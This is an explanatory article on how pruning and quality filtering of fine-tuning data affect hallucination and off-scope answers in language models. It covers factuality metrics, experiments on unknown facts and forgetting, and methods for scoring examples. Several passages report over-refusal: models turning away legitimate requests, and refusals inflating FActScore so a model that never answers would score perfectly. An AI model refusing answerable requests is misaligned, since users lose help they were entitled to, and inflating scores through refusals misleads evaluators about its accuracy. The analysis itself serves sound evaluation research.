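# How pruning and quality filtering of training data affect hallucination and off-scope answers in language models

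## What is being removed, and how the effects are measured

Data pruning removes examples, or parts of examples, from a model's training data. When developers decide what to remove by scoring how good each example is, it is usually called quality filtering. Developers of language models prune partly to save computing time and partly because some training text seems to do harm. A model that imitates weak or unsuitable answers may state falsehoods or answer requests outside its intended scope.

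Pruning can also mean weight pruning, which deletes connections inside a neural network, usually by setting some of its numerical parameters to zero, so that the network runs faster or uses less memory. Unlike data pruning, it shrinks the model rather than the training data.

Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned grammar and many facts, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as completion machines. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model further on instruction data, which consists of prompts paired with answers to imitate. Many developers then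 add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer, but most of the pruning experiments concern SFT.

Instruction datasets can be small enough to edit sentence by sentence. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) worked with 3,468 prompts and answers, the English opening exchanges from a crowdsourced collection called Open Assistant. They point out that a factual answer in such a set teaches a model both how to answer, including the length, detail and confidence to use, and the facts themselves, which the base model may or may not have learned already.

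### What gets deleted

The coarsest kind of filtering removes whole examples. It scores each prompt-and-answer pair, perhaps using a stronger language model as the grader, and discards every pair below a cutoff, along with anything good in it.

Other methods look for unknown facts, meaning claims in the training data that the base model cannot recall when questioned, whether or not the claims are true. One Open Assistant answer included the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. Becker and colleagues put five differently worded questions about this to their base model, Qwen3-4B, and sampled two replies to each. All ten replies gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the procedure cut the 85 percent claim from the training answer and kept the rest. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off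 with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) makes similar cuts, but estimates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to each claim. Because the test depends on what a particular model can recall, the same dataset needs different cuts for different base models.

For summarisation and question answering from documents, filters check training answers against the source text. If the document does not support a statement in an answer, the filter deletes the statement or the whole example. Whether a statement is supported is separate from whether the base model can recall it. The model can fail to recall a well-supported claim, and it can consistently recall a false one.

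Developers can also prune facts that have nothing wrong with them. A dataset may contain more distinct facts than they want to teach, or repeat the same fact many times. Deleting surplus facts reduces the number of distinct facts in the training data, while deleting repeats reduces how often a fact appears and can turn it into a monofact, a fact that appears exactly once.

Finally, developers who want a narrow model may remove off-task material, such as poems and physics questions from the data for a bank's customer-service assistant. The base model's pretraining data still included poems and physics, so leaving them out of SFT removes examples of answering such requests, but not necessarily the ability to answer them.

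### Untrue, unfaithful or out of scope

A factual hallucination is a generated claim that contradicts facts about the world. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error is a generated claim that the supplied source text does not support, such as a summary that places the origin of the Nile in "mountain ranges" when the passage places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. A claim can be unfaithful to its source and still be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the document it was given dates Google's founding to 2001. A fact-checker would accept that answer because it is correct, but a filter for unsupported statements would reject it because it contradicts the document.

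Researchers define hallucination in different ways. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source, while Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, apply the word to content that is either inaccurate or unsupported by evidence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination should be kept separate from factual error, and define it as output inconsistent with the model's training data or input. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says, after the 2024 Paris games, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the statement is false but is not a hallucination by their definition, because it agrees with the training data.

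This objection matters for pruning because a filter for unknown facts compares training answers with the model's memory, whereas the usual evaluation compares the finished model's answers with Wikipedia or a web search. This mismatch is hard to avoid because outsiders cannot search the pretraining data of most models, and even Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. Still, a drop in measured factual hallucination does not by itself show that the model now limits its answers to facts it has learned.

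"Off-scope output" is an even looser term that covers several situations, the simplest being an answer to a request outside the model's assigned task. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) uses "scoping" for the aim of having a model answer only the desired queries and refuse all others. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests 21 single-purpose assistants, set up with written instructions rather than fine-tuning, on 3,351 exam-style questions that none of them should answer. It also measures how often they accept legitimate requests, because a model can do well on one measure and much worse on the other. In English, Llama-3.1 (8B) accepted 99.5 percent of legitimate requests but refused only 25.5 percent of the off-topic questions. Mistral (24B) refused 99.9 percent of the off-topic questions but also turned away more than a quarter of the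 legitimate requests.

A request can also fit the task but have no answer in the supplied material. The prompt in *Learn to Refuse* (2023) includes a knowledge base, with instructions to answer only from it and to refuse questions it does not cover. Under these instructions, an answer from the model's memory is off-scope even if it is correct.

An otherwise proper answer can also contain unrequested content. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators check biographies written by language models and label as irrelevant any fact that did not belong. About 15 percent of the facts from PerplexityAI, an assistant with a search engine attached, received this label, often because it copied search results whether or not they concerned the person. The label is an imperfect measure of padding because it also covers facts that depend on an earlier false statement, which was the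 usual reason for it in the two models without search, ChatGPT and InstructGPT.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. Min and colleagues found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences combined supported and unsupported information, so even a single sentence often can't be judged simply true or false. They therefore scored atomic claims, which are single checkable statements. For example, "She was a Polish chemist born in 1867" contains at least three atomic claims, about her nationality, profession and birth year.

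Becker and colleagues test their models with a procedure typical of the later work. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, and a search step collects evidence for each one. The evidence comes from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google Search for WildHalu, a broader benchmark in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page. A second language model then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it true, false, or "not known" if the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it.

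Each step can go wrong. The splitter may produce a claim like "He has appeared in numerous films", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Becker and colleagues also exclude "not known" claims from every score, so an invention too obscure for any page to refute can go uncounted. Automated judges make errors too. For each of the three systems that Min and colleagues also graded by hand, their best automated version came within two percentage points of the human score, but the best version differed by system, and one version overrated ChatGPT by 17 points. Comparisons between models scored with the same pipeline are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

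Three summary figures come out of this. Suppose there are *n* prompts and the model refuses *r* of them. For each prompt *i* that it does answer, let *aᵢ* be the number of claims judged true or false and *sᵢ* the number judged true. Then, in the version that Becker and colleagues use:

- number of supported claims = Σ *sᵢ*
- percentage supported = 100 × Σ *sᵢ* / Σ *aᵢ*
- FActScore = (100 / *n*) × (*r* + Σ (*sᵢ* / *aᵢ*))

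The percentage supported pools all claims, so answers with more claims count more. FActScore calculates the share of supported claims in each answer and then averages those shares, so every answer counts equally. If one answer has 10 supported claims out of 30 and another has 10 out of 10, the percentage supported is 50 and FActScore is 66.7.

The *r* in the last formula has larger consequences because it counts every refusal as a fully supported answer. Min and colleagues had instead defined FActScore as an average over only the prompts the model answers, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes it as the pooled ratio. Results published as FActScore scores are therefore not always comparable.

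### What refusals do to the score

Suppose a model is asked for ten biographies. It refuses five requests and answers the other five with 20 claims each, half of them supported. It has produced 50 supported claims out of 100, so the percentage supported is 50. If refusals count as fully supported, its FActScore is (5 × 100 + 5 × 50) / 10, or 75. The table compares this model with some others.

| Behaviour on ten prompts | Supported claims | Percentage supported | FActScore, refusals left out | FActScore, refusals counted as fully supported |
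|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten, half right | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuses five, answers five half right | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Answers all ten, three-quarters right | 150 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Refuses all ten | 0 | undefined | undefined | 100 |

In the last column, the model that answers only half the time scores the same as one that makes three times as many true statements, and a model that never answered would get a perfect score.

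Real results are close to the second row. In tests by Becker and colleagues, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 (4B) refused to write 243 of 500 biographies. Its FActScore was 79.3, but only 60.5 percent of its claims were supported, and excluding the refusals lowers the score to about 60. A model produced with Recall Rewrite, the claim-removal method they introduce, refused at nearly the same rate.

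Min and colleagues left refusals out of the average, which is fairer but does not fully solve the problem. In their tests, ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent on the most commonly mentioned people to 16 percent on the rarest. A model that declines to answer about obscure people is therefore scored on easier questions, and its average can rise without any single answer improving.

*HalluLens* tested models on short questions that they should all have been able to answer. Llama-3.1 (405B) was wrong in 26.8 percent of the answers it attempted, against 45.2 percent for GPT-4o. But Llama refused 56.8 percent of the questions and GPT-4o refused 4.1 percent, so GPT-4o answered 52.6 percent of all questions correctly and Llama 31.6 percent. Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

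Pruning experiments are especially prone to this problem because pruning can change how often a model refuses. When a filter leaves too little of a training answer to be useful, some methods replace it with a refusal, so the model trains on examples of refusing. A higher FActScore after pruning could mean that the model makes fewer false claims when it answers, or that it answers less often. Readers can't separate these effects without knowing the number of refusals.

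Short answers cause a milder version of the same problem. Min and colleagues estimated nearly equal FActScores, around 40 percent, for Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per answer and Vicuna about 46. They recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside FActScore. Bang and colleagues also measure recall for long answers by comparing the number of supported claims with a target of 32, so that a short, safe paragraph cannot score well on accuracy alone. Wu and colleagues score helpfulness separately by having GPT-4o compare pairs of answers, with instructions to ignore whether they are true.

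### Telling good refusals from bad ones

A model should refuse a question that has no answer, but refusing one it could have answered is over-refusal. To count both correct refusals and over-refusals, researchers need a test set with both kinds of question. Becker and colleagues use UnknownBench, which pairs ordinary questions with unanswerable ones built on false premises or invented concepts.

Precision of refusals is the share of a model's refusals that are on unanswerable prompts. Recall of refusals is the share of unanswerable prompts that the model refuses. A model that refuses every prompt has perfect recall but poor precision. If it refuses only one prompt, and that prompt is unanswerable, its precision is perfect but its recall is almost zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

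On UnknownBench's invented-concept prompts, the refusals of a Qwen 3 model with ordinary, unpruned SFT had a precision of 79.0 percent and a recall of 43.9 percent. With 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable prompts, that comes to about 44 correct refusals and 12 wrongful ones. Precision would be lower in real use, because half the test prompts are unanswerable and few real users ask about invented things that often. If only one question in ten were unanswerable and the model refused each kind at the same rates, about 29 percent of its refusals would be justified.

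## How training on unknown facts causes hallucination

Suppose an annotator writes a training answer saying that a minor folk singer was born in Leeds, but the base model has no information about her. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to name a birthplace, and it may learn to do the same for other singers it has no information about. By 2023, several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had suggested that fine-tuning encourages hallucination in this way.

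Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short factual questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the Wikidata database. The model had to answer without consulting any documents, a task called closed-book question answering. Short answers are easy to mark, so the experiment avoids most of the scoring problems that come with biographies and other long answers.

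### Sorting facts by how well the model recalls them

To test which facts the base model had already learned, Gekhman and colleagues used a method they called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question, they wrote 10 prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen questions of the same type and their answers. A base model needs such examples to answer at all, and the choice of examples affects its answer.

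The model answered each question under ten prompts. For each prompt, it gave one greedy answer, always outputting the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, sometimes outputting less probable tokens. The share of the 10 greedy answers and the share of the 160 sampled answers that match the reference answer determine the question's category.

| Category | Correct greedy answers | Correct sampled answers | Example question and answer | Share of the dataset |
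|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All | Any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some | Any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least one | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers classify a fact as Unknown only if all 170 of the model's answers are wrong, reasoning that even one correct answer means the model has some association with the fact. The test can still label a known fact Unknown, because it requires an exact match and marks a correct paraphrase as an error. When the researchers read 100 of the mismatches, 90 were real mistakes. Fine-tuned models later answered at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the model can have known few of those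 facts before fine-tuning. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since sorting the full dataset required more than 15 million model answers.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the same balance of 12 question types, and varied only the percentage that were Unknown. They trained the model for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data), by which time it answered every training question correctly.

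The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so no training set could directly teach the model test facts it didn't already know. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, the difference had to come mostly from facts that the base model could recall but the lower-scoring one got wrong. Gekhman and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations.

This metric measures only lost knowledge, which is one of the kinds of hallucination that concern developers. It does not count inventions about subjects the model never knew, faithfulness errors or unrequested content. It also does not distinguish facts that training has erased from facts the model still stores but no longer produces when asked.

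The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as it learned the rest. When half the training examples were Unknown, test accuracy was 43.0 percent at the peak and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. Larger shares of Unknown examples lowered accuracy more, by up to 14 points on the question types used in training. On seven question types absent from training, the drop was smaller but still reached 6 points, so learning the location of an obscure place could make the model less accurate about who founded a company.

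A linear regression summarises the runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

The equation accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a half-Unknown dataset, it predicts that learning the entire Unknown half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the measured drop from the peak to epoch 50. The researchers fitted the equation to these same runs, so the match shows only that a straight line describes them well.

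A set with more Unknown examples has fewer known ones, so the harm might come from a shortage of useful examples. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on what was left. When they stopped training at peak accuracy on the development set, deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on filtered sets were clearly more accurate, by a margin that grew with the share of Unknown examples removed, and their accuracy had barely fallen from its peak.

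The Unknown examples were therefore harmless until the model learned them, and stopping early protected the model about as well as filtering did. That weakens the case for filtering in a short training run on a single task. But when a developer mixes many tasks, each may have a different best stopping point, as Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge. The safe number of epochs also depends on the model and training settings. In later experiments with smaller models, the damage began much sooner than epoch 5.

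### The best-known facts are not the best training set

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it is safest to train only on facts the model recalls perfectly, as would seem to follow if unknown facts do harm. They used a training set for each SLiCK category, all the same size, and one that kept the natural mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown test questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 epochs |
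|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 60.1 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 69.9 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.2 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 67.6 | 95.5 |

MaybeKnown facts, which the base model recalled only some of the time, made the best training set. Models trained on them scored almost 10 points higher on MaybeKnown test questions than models trained on HighlyKnown facts, and almost as high on HighlyKnown test questions. Training on facts the base model recalled inconsistently seems to have made it better at recalling others like them.

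A filter that keeps only the most familiar examples would lose this benefit. With early stopping, it would do worse than no filter. The natural mixture, which was more than a third Unknown, scored 3 points higher than the HighlyKnown set. The strongest evidence for removing Unknown examples is in the last column, where the model trained for 50 epochs on only Unknown facts missed 44 percent of the questions that the base model had answered correctly under every prompt.

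The findings above come from one model, but *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sensitivity in five models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Their closed-book accuracy varied by more than 12 percent depending on how well the base model already knew the training facts. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples could also perform up to 14 percent worse than those fine-tuned on 240.

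### What a model answers when it has nothing to recall

Lost knowledge does not explain the folk singer example, because the base model knew nothing about the singer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuned models answer questions about subjects the base model does not know.

They start from how a model reduces its training error. On a familiar question, the base model already links the question to the right answer, and fine-tuning can build on the link. On an unfamiliar question there is no link to use, but the model can still reduce its error by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as the one distribution of answers, the same for every question, that gives the lowest total error over the unfamiliar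 training examples:

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *sᵢ* is the training answer for example *i*, and *L* is the training error. In SFT the solution is the mix of answers in those examples. They hypothesize that the model falls back on this mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

Researchers tested how unfamiliar training questions affect a model's predictions by changing the answers attached to those questions and leaving everything else alone. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters in the first version and were half B and half C in the second. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions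 shifted towards an even spread and the second's towards B and C.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, whose questions need short written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the new model gave that response more often as familiarity fell, instead of a wrong answer. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, refused at a rate that did not depend on familiarity. The refusals therefore have to be assigned to questions that are unfamiliar to that particular base model.

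Their definition of unfamiliar was much broader than SLiCK's Unknown category. A TriviaQA question qualified if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong, so the base model might have answered it correctly up to 5 times. SLiCK would classify such a question as known, possibly in the valuable MaybeKnown category. Relabelling at this threshold trains the model to refuse some questions it could have answered.

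The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest roughly how many correct answers are lost through relabelling, although they relabelled only Unknown examples. When the Unknown half of a training set was relabelled with "I don't know", the model attempted 58.7 percent of test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Without relabelling, it attempted every question and got 43.0 percent right. Relabelling therefore reduced correct answers to about 36 percent of all questions, a drop of about 7 points, but it also led to far fewer errors. With relabelling, accuracy on attempted questions was the same after 50 epochs as at the early stop.

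Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in reinforcement learning, where the best blind guess depends on the rewards. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing scored better on unfamiliar questions, and the model increasingly guessed. When abstaining carried no penalty, it increasingly abstained.

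Long answers are harder to relabel because a biography usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts. A suitable training answer would omit only the unfamiliar ones, and Kang and colleagues considered such answers expensive to collect. They instead used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers for accuracy. A reward model also makes a blind guess when it cannot judge a claim. One trained on answers written by GPT-3.5 scored unfamiliar claims far too high. Another was trained on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and it scored such claims low. In biographies from ordinary SFT, an average of 47 percent of the facts were true. Reinforcement learning raised that to 53 percent with the first reward model and 64 percent with the second.

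The blind-guess account explains the effect of pruning less clearly than that of relabelling. Deleting unfamiliar examples removes the confident answers that the model would otherwise fall back on, but doesn't give it other answers to use instead. Gekhman and colleagues note that filtering also removes questions that could have taught the model to express uncertainty. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers only wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar.

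### The effect in newer models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2024 experiment, studied lost knowledge again in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They rebuilt the experiment with newer models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, left out the two middle categories, and tested on other HighlyKnown facts. The base model could recall every fact in this test, so a wrong answer after fine-tuning is a much more direct sign of lost knowledge than a lower score in the 2024 experiment.

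The smallest model learned the question format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 percent. When the model began to learn the Unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off once it had learned nearly all of them. Its final accuracy was 78.0 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for a model trained on the known facts alone. The two larger models lost less accuracy, ending at about 85 to 86 percent with the Unknown facts and 95 to 97 percent without them.

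As in 2024, the damage came from learning the Unknown facts, not from their mere presence in the data. When the researchers updated only the model's attention layers, it learned just 1 percent of the Unknown facts and kept 93.1 percent accuracy on the held-out facts.

The models more easily lost facts that the base model had recalled less reliably. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64 to 43 percent, and the two larger models lost 18 to 19 points. Training only on HighlyKnown facts protected the MaybeKnown facts but lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15–17 percent to 4 or 5 percent. The model that had also trained on Unknown facts stayed near 14 percent on WeaklyKnown facts. Together with the MaybeKnown result from 2024, this suggests that training only on HighlyKnown facts is a poor choice for a model that has to recall less familiar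 ones.

Half of the training facts in these experiments were new to the model, an unusually large share. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on facts that the base model had known rose from 82.1 percent to 86.9 percent after three epochs, then fell to 79.5 percent after five. That is 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting accuracy, or about six of the 229 test questions. They did not try Alpaca with the unknown facts removed, so it is unclear how much of the later decline filtering would have prevented.

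### Three explanations for the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. The first is behaviour cloning, the explanation Schulman and others had in mind, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it has grounds to. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts replace old ones as the model runs out of space. The third is interference, in which the model represents similar entities in similar ways, so an adjustment for one also changes its answers about the others.

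These explanations predict different results for new facts whose subjects resemble nothing the model has seen. To test them, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country a place was in. They varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million.

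The model learned all of the new facts in every condition. When the new places had name-like labels, it forgot more real locations as the number of new facts grew, and at a million facts its accuracy on them had fallen 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. Places with name-like labels still caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting, and those with random identifiers caused about 4.

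Limited capacity does not easily explain this result, since a million facts should take up room whatever their subjects are called. Nor does cloned behaviour, because both kinds of label gave the model the same practice in answering questions about unknown places. A further test weakens one possible defence, that the random identifiers look so odd that the model learned to treat them as a separate task. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like label with random ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of each kind and those of real cities (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction), then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

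| Label | Similarity to real cities before training | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting increased gradually with similarity, as expected from interference. A more abrupt change would be more likely if the model had treated odd-looking labels as a separate task.

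A simple model of memory shows how interference could work. Give each subject *x* a vector *kₓ*, its key, and each answer *y* a vector *u_y*. For each stored fact, the memory *W* adds up the product of the answer's vector and the subject's key, and the score of answer *y* for subject *x* is *u_yᵀWkₓ*. The answer with the highest score wins. Training on a new fact about subject *j*, with answer *a*, changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

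η × ⟨*u_y*, *u_a* − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k_j*, *k_h*⟩

where η is the learning rate, *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors overlap. The last factor decides which old facts feel the change. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two keys overlap. If enough such changes add up, Greece overtakes Italy and the model has forgotten where Milan is. A random identifier produces an equally strong push, but its key overlaps much less with Milan's.

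Kaplan and colleagues derive from this that forgetting should increase with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. They use the result to rank cases by forgetting, not to predict amounts, and the measured similarities support that caution. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give a product of about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like labels could not exceed 10,000 even with perfect overlap, yet they caused more than twice as much forgetting. For random identifiers, the overlap that causes forgetting must therefore be much smaller than the measured similarity, perhaps because part of that similarity comes from features common to all place questions.

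Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace these hallucinations to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. They invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, university and major), taught Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) some of them through further pretraining, and then fine-tuned it for three epochs on a mixture of known and new people. As the share of new facts rose, the model attended less to the person's name in the question and made more errors. The effect spread most readily to questions with similar wording.

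Both processes may be at work, but similar wording alone can't be enough to cause forgetting. Every question in the invented-places experiment had the same wording, yet random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. The evidence for interference is also limited, because Kaplan and colleagues tested it on only one type of question. It is less obvious why new facts about the locations of places would disturb answers about who founded a company, as they did in a 2024 experiment.

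The invented-places experiment does not refute Kang and colleagues either. It rules out cloned behaviour as the main cause of forgetting in that setting, but it measures the loss of facts the model used to know. A model could keep all of those facts and still answer confidently when asked about an unfamiliar person.

### Which facts need removing

Kaplan and colleagues did not use overlap to prune a dataset, so its implications for filtering can only be inferred. A filter for unknown facts treats every fact the base model cannot recall as equally harmful. If interference is the main cause of lost knowledge, the facts most worth removing are those about subjects that resemble ones the model already knows, such as people, towns and companies with ordinary names. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a model on thousands of random part numbers probably risks losing much less of the model's general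 knowledge. Exempting such facts from the filter may not help much with general instruction data, where most facts concern things with ordinary names.

Unknown claims about well-known subjects might be the riskiest. The base model that got dark matter's share wrong still had stored knowledge about dark matter, and a new claim about the same subject overlaps with that knowledge as much as any claim could. The invented places do not test this case because the model had no earlier facts about them.

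Training on even harmless-looking part numbers could cause the other kind of error. By Kang and colleagues' reasoning, a model that has learned to answer confidently about every part number in its training data may answer just as confidently about one that does not exist. Adding examples of refusals to the training data would address that problem more directly than pruning.

The distribution of unknown facts also matters. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5 and 100 percent of the facts about one attribute, such as university, with new ones. When they kept the remaining known facts about that attribute, accuracy fell slowly until new facts dominated, then sharply. When they removed those known facts, even a small number of new ones greatly reduced accuracy. Part of this difference may be due to having fewer training examples of the attribute, but the result suggests checking each type of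 question separately. A dataset can have a low share of unknown facts overall and still contain one type of question where every answer is new to the model. For that type, adding some facts the model already knows may work as well as deleting the new ones.

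## Selecting whole training examples by quality or familiarity

Most of the experiments on unknown facts used short questions, each testing a single fact. General instruction datasets mix facts with stories, recipes, code and grammar exercises. Developers who prune them usually give each example one overall score and keep only the highest-scoring ones, often just a few percent. Most of these scores are meant to improve instruction following rather than reduce hallucination, and the two goals can conflict.

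Much of the research uses the Alpaca dataset, which has 52,002 prompts with answers written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some of the answers are wrong or irrelevant, so a filter has plenty to remove.

### Four ways to score quality

The most direct way to select examples is to have a stronger model grade them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. Human judges did too, choosing the filtered model in 63 of 160 comparisons and the full-data model in 33, with the rest tied. A model trained on 9,000 random examples did clearly worse than the filtered model, so the grades helped identify useful examples. Filtering did not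 make the model more knowledgeable than training on the full dataset, though. On the MMLU exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 38.8 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for the random subset and 40.9 percent for the full dataset.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) needs no outside grader. It measures how much a prompt helps the model predict the answer that follows it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, first train the base model briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it has some idea of how to follow instructions. They then calculate, for each prompt *Q* and answer *A*,

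IFD(*Q*, *A*) = *L*(*A* | *Q*) / *L*(*A*)

where *L*(*A* | *Q*) is the model's average prediction error per word of the answer when it sees the prompt, and *L*(*A*) is the same error without the prompt. A low ratio means that the prompt makes the answer easy to predict. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt makes prediction harder, which suggests that prompt and answer don't belong together, so Li, Zhang and colleagues discard those examples. They keep the highest scores below 1. Human judges preferred a model trained on the top 5 percent of Alpaca to one trained on all of it, by 49 comparisons to 26 out of 100.

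*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), which also aims for the strongest possible instruction following, calculates IFD by dividing perplexities instead of errors. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average error, so this version depends on the difference between the two errors, not their ratio. Suppose the errors with and without the prompt are 1 and 2 for one example, and 3 and 4 for another. The original scores are 0.50 and 0.75, but both perplexity scores are 0.37. Both versions give the same examples scores above 1, but they can rank the others differently.

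A third method, CaR, scores examples with a small model trained on expert judgement. Linguists had revised several thousand Alpaca examples, and Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Ranking*, trained a 550-million-parameter model to tell the revised versions from the originals. On held-out pairs, it picked the expert version 84 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for GPT-4, which often favoured the machine-written original. Because ranking by score alone could leave many similar examples, the researchers also sorted Alpaca into 161 clusters by meaning. They then selected the best examples overall and the best few from each cluster, about 1,000 in total.

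Nuggets scores a training example by how often it helps the model as a demonstration. In *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) measured the probability that the base model gave to the correct answer on each of 1,000 test tasks. They then put one candidate example in front of every task and measured again. The candidate's "golden score" is the share of tasks on which the probability rose, so an example that helped on 800 tasks scores 0.8.

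They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied requests where GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10. A LLaMA model trained on the 7,525 examples with scores above 0.8 got 5.34, compared with 4.83 for one trained on all of Alpaca. A stricter cutoff of 0.85 left only 619 examples, and the model trained on them got 4.87. The stricter cutoff also made the model's answers more than 50 percent longer on another test, which matters for hallucination because longer answers usually make more claims.

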